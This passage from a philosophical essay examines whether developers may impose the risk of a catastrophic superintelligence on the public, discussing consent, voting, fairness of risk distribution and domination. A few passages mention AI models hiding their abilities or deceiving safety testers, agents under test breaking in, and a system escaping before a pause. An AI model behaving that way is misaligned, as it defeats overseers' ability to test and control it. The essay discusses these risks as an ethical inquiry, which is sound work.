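Critics can object that "advantage" is too vague to decide real cases, since it could mean a longer life, a richer one, or whatever the person herself prefers. Some courts face a similar problem and ask whether an average, reasonable person would take a precaution if she bore all the costs and received all the benefits. Hansson finds this test too lax, because some people are more cautious than average, and a society that values autonomy should not override their preferences without good reason. This implies that a person's own attitude to risk should count in deciding whether a system works to her advantage. But if her attitude alone settled the question, the most cautious person in town could again forbid all traffic. Hansson can reply that she has to judge the system as a whole, and cannot keep the ambulances and food deliveries while rejecting the traffic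 that makes them possible.

A bigger problem is the baseline in Hansson's two-class example, which compares the lower class's position with life outside society. Almost any modern arrangement is better than that, so a polluter could defend nearly any emission as part of a system that has given its victims hospitals and schools. A better comparison is with the same society without the risk in question. For AI, this means asking whether the hoped-for cures require a superintelligence. If narrower medical systems could deliver most of them at far less risk, people would gain little from accepting the larger danger.

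Competition between developers makes the choice of baseline even more important. Suppose a company expects a careless rival to launch a superintelligence with a 20% risk of extinction. On Bostrom's figures, people can expect 1,120 more years of life if the rival launches, and 1,260 if the company launches first with a 10% risk. The company's launch is therefore to everyone's advantage compared with the rival's, but the rival may believe the same about its own. Each could then meet the condition by pointing to the danger the other creates. To prevent this, the baseline has to leave out risks for which developers are collectively responsible, though a single company that cannot stop its rivals may think this unfair.

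Another objection is that Hansson's criterion leaves open who decides whether a system is equitable. Developers have an interest in the answer, governments may want the technology for themselves, and the people exposed to the risk disagree with one another. Hansson's analysis of power at least requires the analyst to notice when one party is judging its own case. Defenders can reply that courts apply equally contested ideas, such as a fair trial, and that people can often recognise a clear injustice without agreeing on a complete theory of justice. This reply is convincing for the examples of the repairman and the two-class society, but less so for a technology whose benefits nobody has yet seen, because any judgment about how those benefits will be distributed would have to rely on promises.

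Hansson's 2003 criterion does not require anyone's permission. Suppose a launch would be safe enough to benefit every person on Earth, with a binding plan to share the gains fairly. A woman studies the plan, agrees that it would probably benefit her, and still refuses to have her life put at risk. The 2003 criterion allows the developers to go ahead without her consent. The later version entitles her to some influence over the decision, though the others could still outvote her.

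## Can a risk to everyone be voluntary or consented to?

The later version of Hansson's criterion allows other people to outvote a woman who refuses to let AI developers put her life at risk. Outvoting her is legitimate only if a group can consent on behalf of a member who says no. A vote may be unnecessary for some people, though, because they have arguably already accepted the risk by taking a job at an AI company or paying for a chatbot.

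The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1997 that how voluntarily someone runs a risk depends on what she knows about it, what alternatives she has and how much she would have to give up to avoid it. A tenant who breathes radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, runs the risk involuntarily if she has never heard of it. If a neighbour tells her about it but she cannot afford to move, she is hardly any freer to avoid it.

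### The engineer, the subscriber and the farmer

An engineer at an AI laboratory knows more about the danger than almost anyone, earns a good salary and could find other work, so her job is about as voluntary as jobs get. Her exposure to the risk of extinction is not voluntary in the same way, because quitting would not end it. A miner who quits, by contrast, is no longer at risk from rockfalls. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, no longer adds to the danger he warned about, but he is as exposed to it as before. His former colleagues chose to help create the risk, which weakens any complaint they might make about it, but they did not choose to be exposed to it any more than he did.

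Someone who pays for a chatbot accepts that it may give her wrong answers or mishandle her data, and she can avoid both by cancelling. But cancelling lowers the chance of a catastrophe by an amount too small to measure. Companies might slow down if millions of customers left together, but she can't arrange that on her own. She may also have heard little about the danger. Anthropic's investors are better informed, since the company warned them of it in a filing. Someone who takes that warning seriously can decline to invest, but will still be exposed to the risk.

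A farmer who has never used AI has no subscription to cancel and may not know there is anything to avoid. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that if extremely powerful AI existed, everyone in Washington would know it, but "people in rural parts might not". Häggström quotes the remark to make a different point, that a misaligned AI might hide its abilities from Washington too.

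By Sunstein's measures, the risk of extinction is involuntary for nearly everyone, including people who know all about it, because nobody can avoid it at any price. The heads of the leading laboratories come closest to taking the risk voluntarily, but even they can stop only their own company's contribution to it. People may still consent to an involuntary risk, as patients who did not choose to fall ill can consent to a dangerous operation.

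### A veto for everyone

In medicine, consent includes the power to refuse. A patient with no medical training can refuse an operation even if many expert physicians recommend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recalls Plato's argument against democracy, that just as a sick man must go to a physician, people who want good government must go to someone able to govern. Most people now reject both his politics and his medical ethics.

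MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, thought that consent was also the most promising way to justify central decisions that impose risks on the public. He expected little from attempts to settle how safe is safe enough by appealing to justice, rights or efficiency. But he held that nobody can obtain the actual consent of large numbers of people, and simple arithmetic supports him. If 10,000 people live near a planned factory and each is 99.9% likely to agree to it, the chance that all of them agree is

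0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. If only one person in a million refused to accept the risk from AI, 8,000 people would have refused.

Hansson concludes that informed consent does not fit decisions of this kind. If everyone has a veto, somebody will block nearly every large project. He thinks anything weaker than a veto isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström, who quotes the phrase, accepts the dilemma. He thinks universal vetoes would have stopped the technological progress that created much of the world's wealth, and that without them some people have to live with projects they never agreed to.

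Hansson also objects that planners often cannot say exactly who would be affected. This difficulty does not arise with extinction, which would affect everyone. Another objection, which applies fully to AI, is that asking for consent invites the public to accept or reject a finished proposal, when people should have a part in the whole decision, including the choice of alternatives. For example, people asked only whether to launch a superintelligence could not reply that they would prefer narrower medical systems.

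A strict consent rule would also forbid having children. Every child will face illness, grief and eventually death, and no parent can ask for the child's consent beforehand. Some philosophers accept this conclusion because they think it is wrong to inflict serious harm on someone without her consent. They add that a couple who stay childless wrong nobody, since a person who never exists has no rights to violate. Most readers will instead think the rule must be mistaken.

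The objection defeats the rule that nobody may ever impose a serious risk without consent. It is weaker against the more modest rule that anyone who wants to endanger people should first ask those who are able to answer. Parents cannot break this rule, because there is nobody to ask, but AI developers can, since most of the people they endanger are adults who could say yes or no.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, distinguishes benefits that reduce something bad from "pure benefits", which don't. He thinks it especially hard to justify imposing a risk of great harm for a pure benefit. It seems right to drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians in slightly more danger. It would be wrong to drive that way just to make someone's pleasure more intense. By this standard, a developer who hopes to cure diseases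 has a better case for imposing risk than one who hopes to make comfortable people more comfortable. The distinction doesn't help parents justify having a child, because Knutsson suggests that a newly created person's happiness may be a pure benefit. His main concern is extreme suffering, so the distinction has less bearing on a catastrophe that kills people quickly.

### Consent inferred from behaviour

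If developers cannot ask everyone, perhaps they can find out in some other way what people accept. MacLean describes three models of consent for this purpose. Each can justify a decision more strongly than the last, but is also more controversial. Philosophers have since applied similar models to geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for instance by spraying sulphate particles high into the air. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to powerful AI, because its effects would reach virtually everyone on Earth.

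Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines explicit, implied and hypothetical consent. Consent is implied, or tacit, when people have not been asked but their conduct supposedly shows that they agree. On this model, people who accept one technology also consent to another with a similar risk. Starr reasoned similarly from accident records, and other writers do so from market prices.

It is hard to find a technology similar to superintelligence that people have accepted. Nuclear weapons could also kill a large part of humanity, but governments developed them in secret. That people still live with them shows only that they had no way to refuse. Wong adds that implied consent depends on an objective measure of risk, which is not available when the odds are unknown. Implied consent also assumes that people's values are the same when they shop as in public life and do not change over time.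 It favours rule by experts, because whoever claims to know the right measure can announce that the public has consented without asking anyone.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no more agreed to have her life put at risk than someone who switches on a lamp has agreed to a reactor next door, so a company can't treat its hundreds of millions of users as having consented. Public silence is not agreement either. When the chair of a committee asks for objections and hears none, the members have consented, because they know the question, could easily speak up, and would make a difference by objecting, but the farmer is not in that position.

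### Consent that people would give

The third model, hypothetical consent, is based on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Rawls's and Harsanyi's imaginary meetings are examples. Wong notes that a philosopher can also imagine people in conditions closer to real life, with unequal power and scarce resources.

Hypothetical consent suits defenders of an early launch. On Bostrom's figures, even a launch with a 10% risk of extinction greatly lengthens expected life, so any sensible person would seem bound to agree. But Wong explains that since nobody has really consented, it is unclear where hypothetical consent gets its authority. If it comes from the values that would lead people to agree, we could appeal to those values directly. So a developer who tells the public "you would all agree if you understood the figures" is only repeating the expected-value argument.

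The result also depends on how the philosopher imagines the person. By Bostrom's formulas, she should tolerate far less risk if she discounts later years, and the philosopher chooses her discount rate. Wong raises a deeper disagreement about geoengineering. It could change the conditions in which people flourish, so their answers would depend on their ideas of a good life, and reasonable people's ideas of that are incompatible. The same is true of AI, since some people would give a great deal for another thousand years of life, while others would not want them for religious or other reasons.

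Häggström expects some defenders to claim that people misunderstand their own preferences, and that these preferences actually match Bostrom's calculation. He calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that offers people very long lives in exchange for a 95% chance of killing everyone. Hypothetical consent is more useful for ruling plans out than for justifying them. If even hypothetical, well-informed people would refuse a plan, its supporters can hardly claim to act on the public's behalf.

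### Consent by vote

Collective consent is real agreement reached by a procedure, such as a vote, that binds even those who disagree. MacLean's *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (1986) starts from the familiar idea that a government's legitimacy depends on the consent of the governed, and considers what counts as consent when opinions are divided. His example is regulators. Legislators created most of the agencies that decide how much risk is acceptable, but not to do whatever they please.

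Wong separates the legitimacy of an institution from that of its decisions, because a legitimate parliament can make an illegitimate decision. He describes how, in 2009, the geoengineering researchers Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer wanted scientists to obtain informed consent for their research, but by 2013 wanted legitimate political institutions to decide instead, as long as these represented everyone affected and respected their moral rights. Wong thinks this choice depends on a person's ideal of democracy. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will tend to demand explicit consent, while those who trust elected representatives may be satisfied with consent to the institution. Two people with identical views about AI could therefore disagree over whether an act of parliament would be enough to count as consent.

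Supporters of voting can tell the woman who refuses that nobody can opt out of the risk, so either the launch goes ahead against her will or her refusal blocks it for everyone who wanted it. An equal vote gives her as much influence as anyone else can have without a veto.

But a majority cannot authorise just anything. Wong cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that consent cannot normally justify some things, such as slavery. The residents of a village may not vote to play Russian roulette on one of their neighbours. A launch is less objectionable, because the voters would face the danger themselves. It is more like a village voting to build a dam just upstream, except that people who distrusted the launch could not move away from the danger, as villagers could.

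Some defenders of collective consent would give each person influence in proportion to what she has at stake, with a veto only in suitable cases. This works well for a factory, where a neighbour who would breathe the fumes deserves more say than a customer who would save a little money. It gives no clear answer about extinction. If a threat to someone's life gave her a veto, everyone would have one, and Hansson's problem would return. If influence depended on years of life at stake, a person with 60 years left would have twelve times as many votes as a person with five. But the person with five years left might be hoping for a cure, without which he will soon lose everything he has. Counting each life as an equal stake would mean going back to one vote each.

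Others question whether people always have the authority to refuse. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that consent to solar geoengineering is "not absolute" and can be overridden. They write in the context of worsening climate change and slow political action. An AI developer who used their argument would have to show a comparable emergency. Disease may not qualify, because although it kills enormous numbers of people, it is long-standing and medicine is, for the most part, slowly making progress against it.

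### A majority of the world

Häggström's case for a vote rests on more than the chance of extinction. Even if the companies succeed, he expects them to "wreak havoc in every sector of the labor market" and transform every part of society. He therefore sees going ahead without clear democratic consent as an injustice against all of us. In his 2025 paper he calls for elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed about it. In his 2026 essay he goes further, calling for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

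He does not say how large a solid majority is. The table shows how many people would remain exposed without having agreed.

| Share of 8 billion people who agree | People who have not agreed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 3.9 billion |
| 60% | 3.2 billion |
| 75% | 2 billion |
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

A literal majority of the population is also a very demanding standard. If about 70% of the world's people are adults and 60% of those adults voted, voters would make up about 42% of humanity, so even a unanimous yes would fall short. A workable rule would have to require a majority of voters or of adults, and organisers would have to set a minimum turnout.

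Ordinary elections are a poor test of consent because voters choose between parties that differ on taxes, schools and much else. A government could win on taxes and then claim a mandate to allow superintelligence, which is why Häggström wants AI to dominate the campaign. A referendum would better separate the question from other issues. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people at random, let them hear from experts on every side and ask for a recommendation. The members would be far better informed than most voters, but there would be only a few hundred of them, and nobody else would have consented. Many countries don't hold free elections, so a worldwide vote would need the cooperation of their rulers or some way around them.

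Voters would also need to know how dangerous AI is, and Häggström doubts that the companies' own safety tests can establish this. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A sufficiently capable model might also hide some of its abilities or otherwise deceive its testers. The testers could then trust the results only if they already knew that the model was not deceiving them, which makes the procedure circular.

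People can consent to a risk whose odds are unknown. Patients do so when they take experimental drugs, provided that doctors tell them nobody has measured the dangers. Voters could likewise agree to an unknown risk if they knew it was unknown, but their consent would not be valid if companies presented a guess as a measurement. A drug trial differs, however, in that each volunteer risks only her own health, so a cautious outsider has no reason to object.

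How much the information matters depends on what the vote is for. One influential defence of democracy rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose a question has a right answer and each voter independently has a 60% chance of finding it. A majority of three voters will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 will be right only about 2% of the time. A confusing subject and a one-sided advertising campaign could easily reduce voters' chances that far, and voters who all believed the same advertisement would not be independent either.

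In Häggström's argument, a vote is for more than accuracy, which a government could get from a panel of good forecasters. Its purpose is closer to that of a patient's veto. Doctors need a patient's permission because it is her body, however little she knows about medicine. On that view, a poorly informed majority still has the right to refuse a launch, although it would be much harder to treat its approval as informed consent.

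A vote can also come too late. Wong reports the worry that geoengineering research leads to deployment because it creates vested interests and institutional momentum. With AI, part of the danger may come before any release, as the break-ins by AI agents under test in 2026 showed. Under Bostrom's plan to develop a superintelligence quickly and pause before general use, the system could escape before the pause. To have a meaningful say, people would have to vote before developers build the system.

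### Foreigners, children and people not yet born

Most of the companies involved are American, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. If Congress gave a company legal permission to launch, that would bind an American who voted no, but it is hard to see why it should bind a farmer in Nigeria, who has no vote in American elections. Supporters of the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering research, appeal to the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For AI, this would require at least a treaty, ratified by each government on behalf of its citizens. Ratification by an unelected government would be weak evidence of what its citizens want. Wong also mentions a proposal that researchers whose work could affect Indigenous peoples should seek consent through those peoples' own customary laws and procedures, which a national parliament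 may not represent.

Countries already endanger foreigners without asking them, for instance by burning coal, so an American AI company could fairly complain if critics demanded foreign consent only for AI. The critics can reply that people have a stronger claim to be asked when the danger is greater, and that coal companies should have asked too.

Parents consent to operations on their children, but they are supposed to decide for the child's benefit, and in many countries a court can overrule them if they do not. A voter, however, may vote for her own advantage. This could change the result, because by Bostrom's first formula older people can gain from a launch at risks that are too high for younger ones. A ballot without children could therefore approve a greater risk than the whole population would, unless adults voted with their children in mind, as many would.

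People who do not exist yet cannot consent. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) thinks that informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that descendants would inherit, and that debates about the real or presumed consent of future generations are "mired in philosophical confusion". The same probably holds for AI, since a launch that caused extinction would leave no later generation whose refusal the developers had ignored. Longtermists can still object that a great many good lives would never begin, but that objection concerns the value of those lives rather than consent.

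### "Strong public buy-in"

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Public support would therefore be required even if scientists agreed that development was safe. An analyst who cared only about expected outcomes would have no reason to add that requirement, except as a safeguard in case the scientists were wrong.

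Together the conditions come fairly close to informed consent. The public would decide after scientists had settled the question of safety, so voters would not have to judge the technical dispute. The signatories also want a ban on development, so people would be asked before the system exists. Nobody could go ahead while the public remained undecided.

"Buy-in" is a vaguer standard than consent. It could mean a referendum, a favourable opinion poll or merely an absence of protest. Häggström's solid majority would be harder to achieve, but also harder to fake. Two-thirds of Americans might be enthusiastic while most people elsewhere opposed the project. Companies could also create enthusiasm by advertising, or by releasing products so useful that people no longer wanted to ask where the research was heading. It is also unclear who would decide whether there was enough buy-in. Companies would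 be judging their own case, and a government racing against a rival country might be no more impartial.

The signatories had little existing law to build on when they made their demand. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes the rules in force early that year. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, bans AI systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people and requires that operators be able to shut certain systems down safely. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. Druzin and colleagues point out that the treaty does not specifically address the risk of extinction, and that the AI Act does not address it directly either. In the United States, President Trump revoked an order on AI safety that his predecessor had issued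 in 2023.

California came closest to a public decision. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He rejected one particular set of rules. He did not ask Californians to accept a chance of extinction, and he could not have accepted it for anyone outside the state. The veto is therefore weak support for a developer who might argue that Californians decided, through the officials they elected, to let the work continue.

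Developers may legally do whatever no law forbids, so they do not need anyone's permission where legislators have not acted. That freedom is useful, but the absence of a law does not amount to consent if legislators never considered the question. Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have a duty to act. On their reading of international law, the right to life obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction even without scientific certainty about its size. If they are right, a government could not escape this duty by winning a referendum, just as it could not use one to escape its duty to protect people from murder. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle on which their argument rests.

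In August 2025 Häggström wrote that the elections and informed electorate he wanted did not exist: "At present, we have none of this." In his 2026 essay he still treats the public's permission as something developers have yet to seek, and he fears that someone in Amodei's position might launch a superintelligence without asking for it. Legislators could address his concern by asking the people at risk whether the launch should happen and accepting a refusal. Rules on testing, reporting or fines may make a launch safer, but legislators can pass all of them without asking anyone that question.

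## What would make a catastrophic AI risk fair?

Suppose legislators did ask, and most of the world's people voted for a launch. Those who voted no could still call the arrangement unfair. They might object that they face more danger than other people, that they share the danger while others collect the benefits, or that a few people held power over whether they lived. The neighbours of a polluting factory can often make all three objections at once, so it rarely matters which one they mean. It matters with superintelligence because extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else, which weakens the first objection.

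### Three ways to lose one life

The council of a hypothetical island of 1,000 people must choose between three policies. Under the sacrifice, one particular islander, Anna, will certainly die. Under the lottery, one islander chosen at random will die. Under the gamble, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all the islanders die, and otherwise nobody does. Each policy carries one expected death, so an analyst who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer any of them.

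| | Sacrifice | Lottery | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's chance of dying | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Anyone else's chance of dying | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Number of deaths | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Do all the islanders share one fate? | No | No | Yes |

Most people would find the sacrifice the hardest to accept. The economist Peter Diamond gave a well-known explanation in 1967. Suppose it would be equally good for either of two people to receive some benefit. On an expected-value view, tossing a coin for it is then no better than giving it to either of them outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both a fair chance. He accepted that someone choosing for herself may care only about final outcomes, but thought a society also has reason to care about how it reaches them.

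Awkwardly, his argument seems to call for another toss once the coin has landed, since one person is then about to get everything and the other nothing, just as if nobody had tossed it. Diamond's defenders can answer that the loser has already had her chance. Anna's family might accept that answer after a lottery, but nobody could give it to them after the sacrifice, because she had no such chance.

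Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish equity in the process (ex ante) from equity in the resulting deaths (ex post). The lottery treats the islanders equally ex ante but not ex post, when one is dead and 999 are alive. The gamble treats them equally both ex ante and ex post.

The philosopher Luc Bovens (2014) studies the same three patterns in *Evaluating risky prospects*, using an example about three people and contaminated food. He adds a safe alternative, regulation, under which each person loses a third of the well-being they would get from eating the food unharmed. He chose the numbers so that average expected well-being is the same in all four cases. A policy analyst who cares about how well-being is distributed can then object to some of the risky policies, and which ones she objects to depends on her concerns.

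| What concerns the analyst | Policies she ranks below regulation |
|---|---|
| Unequal chances beforehand | Sacrifice |
| Unequal outcomes | Sacrifice and lottery |
| Catastrophe | Gamble |
| The risk each person runs | Lottery and gamble |

The last row looks perverse because it permits Anna's sacrifice. Her death is certain, so nobody on the island runs a risk in the sense of facing an uncertain future. Bovens grants that this would be an inhumane way to regulate food, but he thinks a concern with uncertainty makes sense elsewhere, such as when a college prefers a reliable admission test to one that leaves much to chance.

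A superintelligence that might kill everyone is a gamble of this kind. Everyone is equally likely to die, and no victim ends up worse off than a survivor, since there are no survivors. Extinction is therefore not unfair in the sense of being an unequal risk, but that is a weak defence of it. Someone who cared only about equal outcomes would have to say that a one-in-three chance of all three of Bovens's people dying together is just as good as safe regulation. Hardly anyone would agree, so equality cannot be all that matters.

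The complaint about unequal risk does apply to smaller disasters. A plague designed with the help of AI might kill a tenth of humanity, and would probably kill more people where there are few hospitals. Even extinction would take 60 years of life from one person and five from another.

A risk can also be fairer when it is distributed unequally. Bovens compares deaths among a few base jumpers, who parachute from cliffs and buildings, with the same number of deaths among many urban cyclists. He thinks it reasonable to spend public money on the cyclists first, because the jumpers are more responsible for the danger they face. If AI developers could confine the danger to themselves, the risk would be extremely unequal, but the rest of us would have little reason to object.

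### The price of spreading risk evenly

Sharing a risk equally can make a disaster more likely. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved a general version of this claim in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose that either one of two workers faces a 20% risk alone, or each faces an independent 10% risk. The expected number of people harmed is the same, but only the second option could harm both workers, with a probability of 1%.

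| | One worker faces 20% | Each worker faces 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 80% | 81% |
| One worker dies | 20% | 18% |
| Both die | 0% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The equal split creates a 1% chance of losing both workers, but it also raises the chance of losing neither by one percentage point. Keeney showed that a planner who judges policies only by the number of deaths and prefers to share risks equally must favor this spread, which he called being "risk prone". A planner who judges the same way but is averse to catastrophes dislikes the spread, so she must prefer putting the whole risk on one worker.

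A planner can avoid the contradiction by counting fairness separately from the number of deaths, but she must still decide how much extra risk of catastrophe to accept for a fairer distribution. Other formal ideas of fairness also conflict. Fishburn's *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) works out which of six conditions that a fair distribution of risk between two people might satisfy are compatible.

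Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that Keeney assumed independent risks, which limits how far his result applies to real catastrophes. If a single explosion would kill both workers, each still faces a 10% risk, so the risk is distributed as equally as before. But the chance that both die rises from 1% to 10%, because the two deaths now have a common cause.

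With a superintelligence, the common cause would affect the whole world. Developers might reduce the danger by trying a new system in one isolated place first, so that a failure there would kill thousands of people rather than billions. But the people living there would then bear more risk than everyone else, for everyone else's benefit. Developers would face Keeney's conflict as a practical choice between a small unfairness and a larger danger.

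It is unclear how most people would choose between the two. Suppose the islanders had a fourth option, in which each faces a separate one-in-1,000 risk. There would be about a 37% chance of no deaths, the same chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. In 1982, Hammerton and colleagues asked people to choose between separate risks of this kind and the certain death of one person whom nobody could yet identify. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* reports that a majority seemed more concerned with avoiding catastrophe than with spreading the risk equally.

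Later studies mostly point the other way. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between policies with lives at stake. People accepted the more catastrophic option in 13 and avoided it in three, and the other three were mixed. This is surprising, since people react so strongly to large accidents. But the questions were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people.

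The answers also depended on the wording. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a hypothetical disease was expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% of people took the gamble. When the same options were described as 200 lives saved for certain or a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option.

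Sometimes there are good reasons to prefer a shared fate. Rheinberger and Treich recall the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. Each person's chance of dying is the same however they divide themselves, but if they all take one plane, nobody is left to mourn the others. Extinction would also spare everyone grief, but the family's choice makes sense partly because the rest of the world will go on without them, which it would not do after extinction.

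### Who gains if it goes well

Keeney (1980), in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, observes that a small group often bears the risk of projects such as power plants while a different group gets the benefits. Superintelligence could do nearly the opposite, exposing everyone to the risk of extinction while a small group gets most of the benefits.

Bostrom's formula shows how much each person would have to gain for the launch to be worth her while. If she has 40 years left and the risk is 10%, a successful launch must give her at least

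40 / 0.9 ≈ 44.4

years, or about four and a half more than she would have had. The table gives the same figure for other people and other risks.

| Years left without superintelligence | Years needed at a 2% risk | At a 10% risk | At a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 40 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 80 |
| 60 | 61.2 | 66.7 | 120 |

These are very small gains compared with the 1,400 years that Bostrom thinks possible. A launch could therefore benefit everyone and still be very unfair, if most people received a few extra years and the owners of the technology received centuries. Hansson's requirement of an equitable system would rule this out. Investors who put equal capital into a company receive equal shares of the profit. A launch would stake the life of every person on Earth, so each person also seems entitled to a substantial share of any gains.

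Developers can reply that they and their investors also contributed work and money, and that nobody would have built the medicine without the hope of profit. That is a reason to pay them well for their contribution, but it doesn't entitle them to the reward for a risk that eight billion other people also ran.

Who profits can also affect when a launch happens. Bostrom notes that some people may want an earlier launch for glory, profit or influence, and by his formula, the more someone expects to gain, the more risk she should accept. If the people who choose the date expect to gain much more than everyone else, they will tend to accept more risk than is good for others. Sharing the gains widely would weaken that tendency.

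The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed doubt that the gains from AI will spread by themselves. Even assuming reasonable precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for five kinds of risk, one of which was the centralization of power and another inequality and unemployment. Given the broad definition of catastrophe, these are forecasts of harms short of mass death, which could happen even if AI systems do what their owners want.

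### At someone else's mercy

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said he did not want to be the cars' "real-world mistake", and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family to take part in a test. In March 2020, janitors in San Francisco found out that they had been cleaning offices used by people with the coronavirus, and their employers had not warned them.

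Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use these cases to ask what is wrong with imposing a risk that never turns into harm. The car missed the boy, and a bank cleaner in much the same position as the janitors did not catch the virus. Maheshwari and Nyholm think such people are dominated, in a sense taken from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One person dominates another when she can interfere with the other's choices whenever she likes and with impunity. Philosophers in Pettit's tradition, republicanism, give the example of an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. Although nobody interferes with him, he is not free, because the master could change his mind at any time.

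On their account, a dominating risk has three features: a difference in power, dependence on the person who imposes the risk, and the absence of any check on that person's decision. Each is a matter of degree. A swimming coach has some power over a pupil's safety, but the pupil can easily find another coach. The cleaners would have risked their jobs by refusing to work.

AI developers who could launch a superintelligence would have much more power than the cleaners' employers. Nobody can leave the planet to avoid the risk. Courts and regulators can punish a company for ordinary damage but not for extinction, so the company would face no penalty for causing it beyond the deaths of its own staff. A cautious company that voluntarily delays a launch resembles the kind master. Its decision may be right, and it makes people safer, but their safety still depends on the company's goodwill.

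The account also explains an objection to some outcomes that the expected-value analyses would count as successes. Suppose a superintelligence permanently took control from humans, who then lived long and comfortable lives but depended entirely on the machine continuing to treat them well. Someone who values freedom in the republican sense would regard this dependence as a serious loss, although it is uncertain whether a machine can have a will of its own in the sense the theory needs.

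Payment does not end domination. The enslaved man is still unfree if his master gives him money, and the residents of Chandler would still have had no say if Google had sent each of them a cheque. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend giving exposed people a role in the decision, ways to contest it, and institutions that can check those who impose risks. They would also amend Hansson's criterion to rule out any system of risk-taking that involves domination. A vote is one way to give people control, but an independent regulator that could stop a launch, and that citizens could challenge in court, would also reduce a developer's domination over them. This condition is therefore easier to meet than Häggström's demand for the consent of most of the world.

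Critics might say that the account condemns too much, because even someone who throws a frisbee in a park imposes a slight risk on strangers whenever he likes. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is a reason against an act, but one that benefits can outweigh, as they do in the park. Elsewhere in the article, though, they write that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever the benefits. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the difference is crucial for AI, where the possible benefits are vast.

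Even on the weaker version, large benefits do not excuse a developer who refuses all checks. The benefits come from the medicine, and people could have both the medicine and a regulator. The developer would have to show that any effective check would destroy most of the benefit, for instance because a rival without such checks would launch first.

One could also object that the risk isn't the real problem. The janitors' employers already had power over them, so exposing them to the virus might be just one more result of an unequal relationship. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that a new risk can deepen existing domination or extend it to another part of a person's life. The objection is weaker for AI. A farmer who has never used a chatbot has no earlier relationship with the companies that build them, so it would be the launch that gave them power over his life.

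The domination account is harder to apply to children, because Pettit's theory concerns how adults should treat one another, and nobody expects a baby to be independent of other people's will. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that putting a child in danger may be wrong for some other reason, such as a failure of care. Since around three people in ten are children, the account can explain only part of what would be wrong with endangering everyone.

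### What nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualism offers a way to weigh all these complaints together. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains two rules for deciding what is reasonable. First, each objection must come from the standpoint of a single person, so small complaints from many people do not add up to a large one. Second, a person cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

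Endörfer illustrates this with the case of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. A utilitarian might have to approve if the total discomfort were great enough. A contractualist compares Bob's objection to being killed with each other person's objection to slight discomfort, and Bob's is stronger however many others there are.

Contractualists have to decide whether a person's objection to a risk is based on the chance of being harmed or on the harm itself. Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and lives under a flight path. Over a lifetime, each of ten million people like him has a one-in-a-million chance of injury from falling aircraft parts. Jeb loses an arm this way.

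Ex ante contractualists, such as Johann Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar, consider what each person could object to beforehand. Each of the ten million could object only to a tiny risk, and passengers could object more strongly to losing air travel, so flying is permissible. Ex post contractualists consider how people will end up. We can expect about ten people to suffer injuries like Jeb's. We don't know who they are, but each will have lost much more than a passenger who had to stay at home, so ex post contractualists must forbid flying unless someone can make up for the loss.

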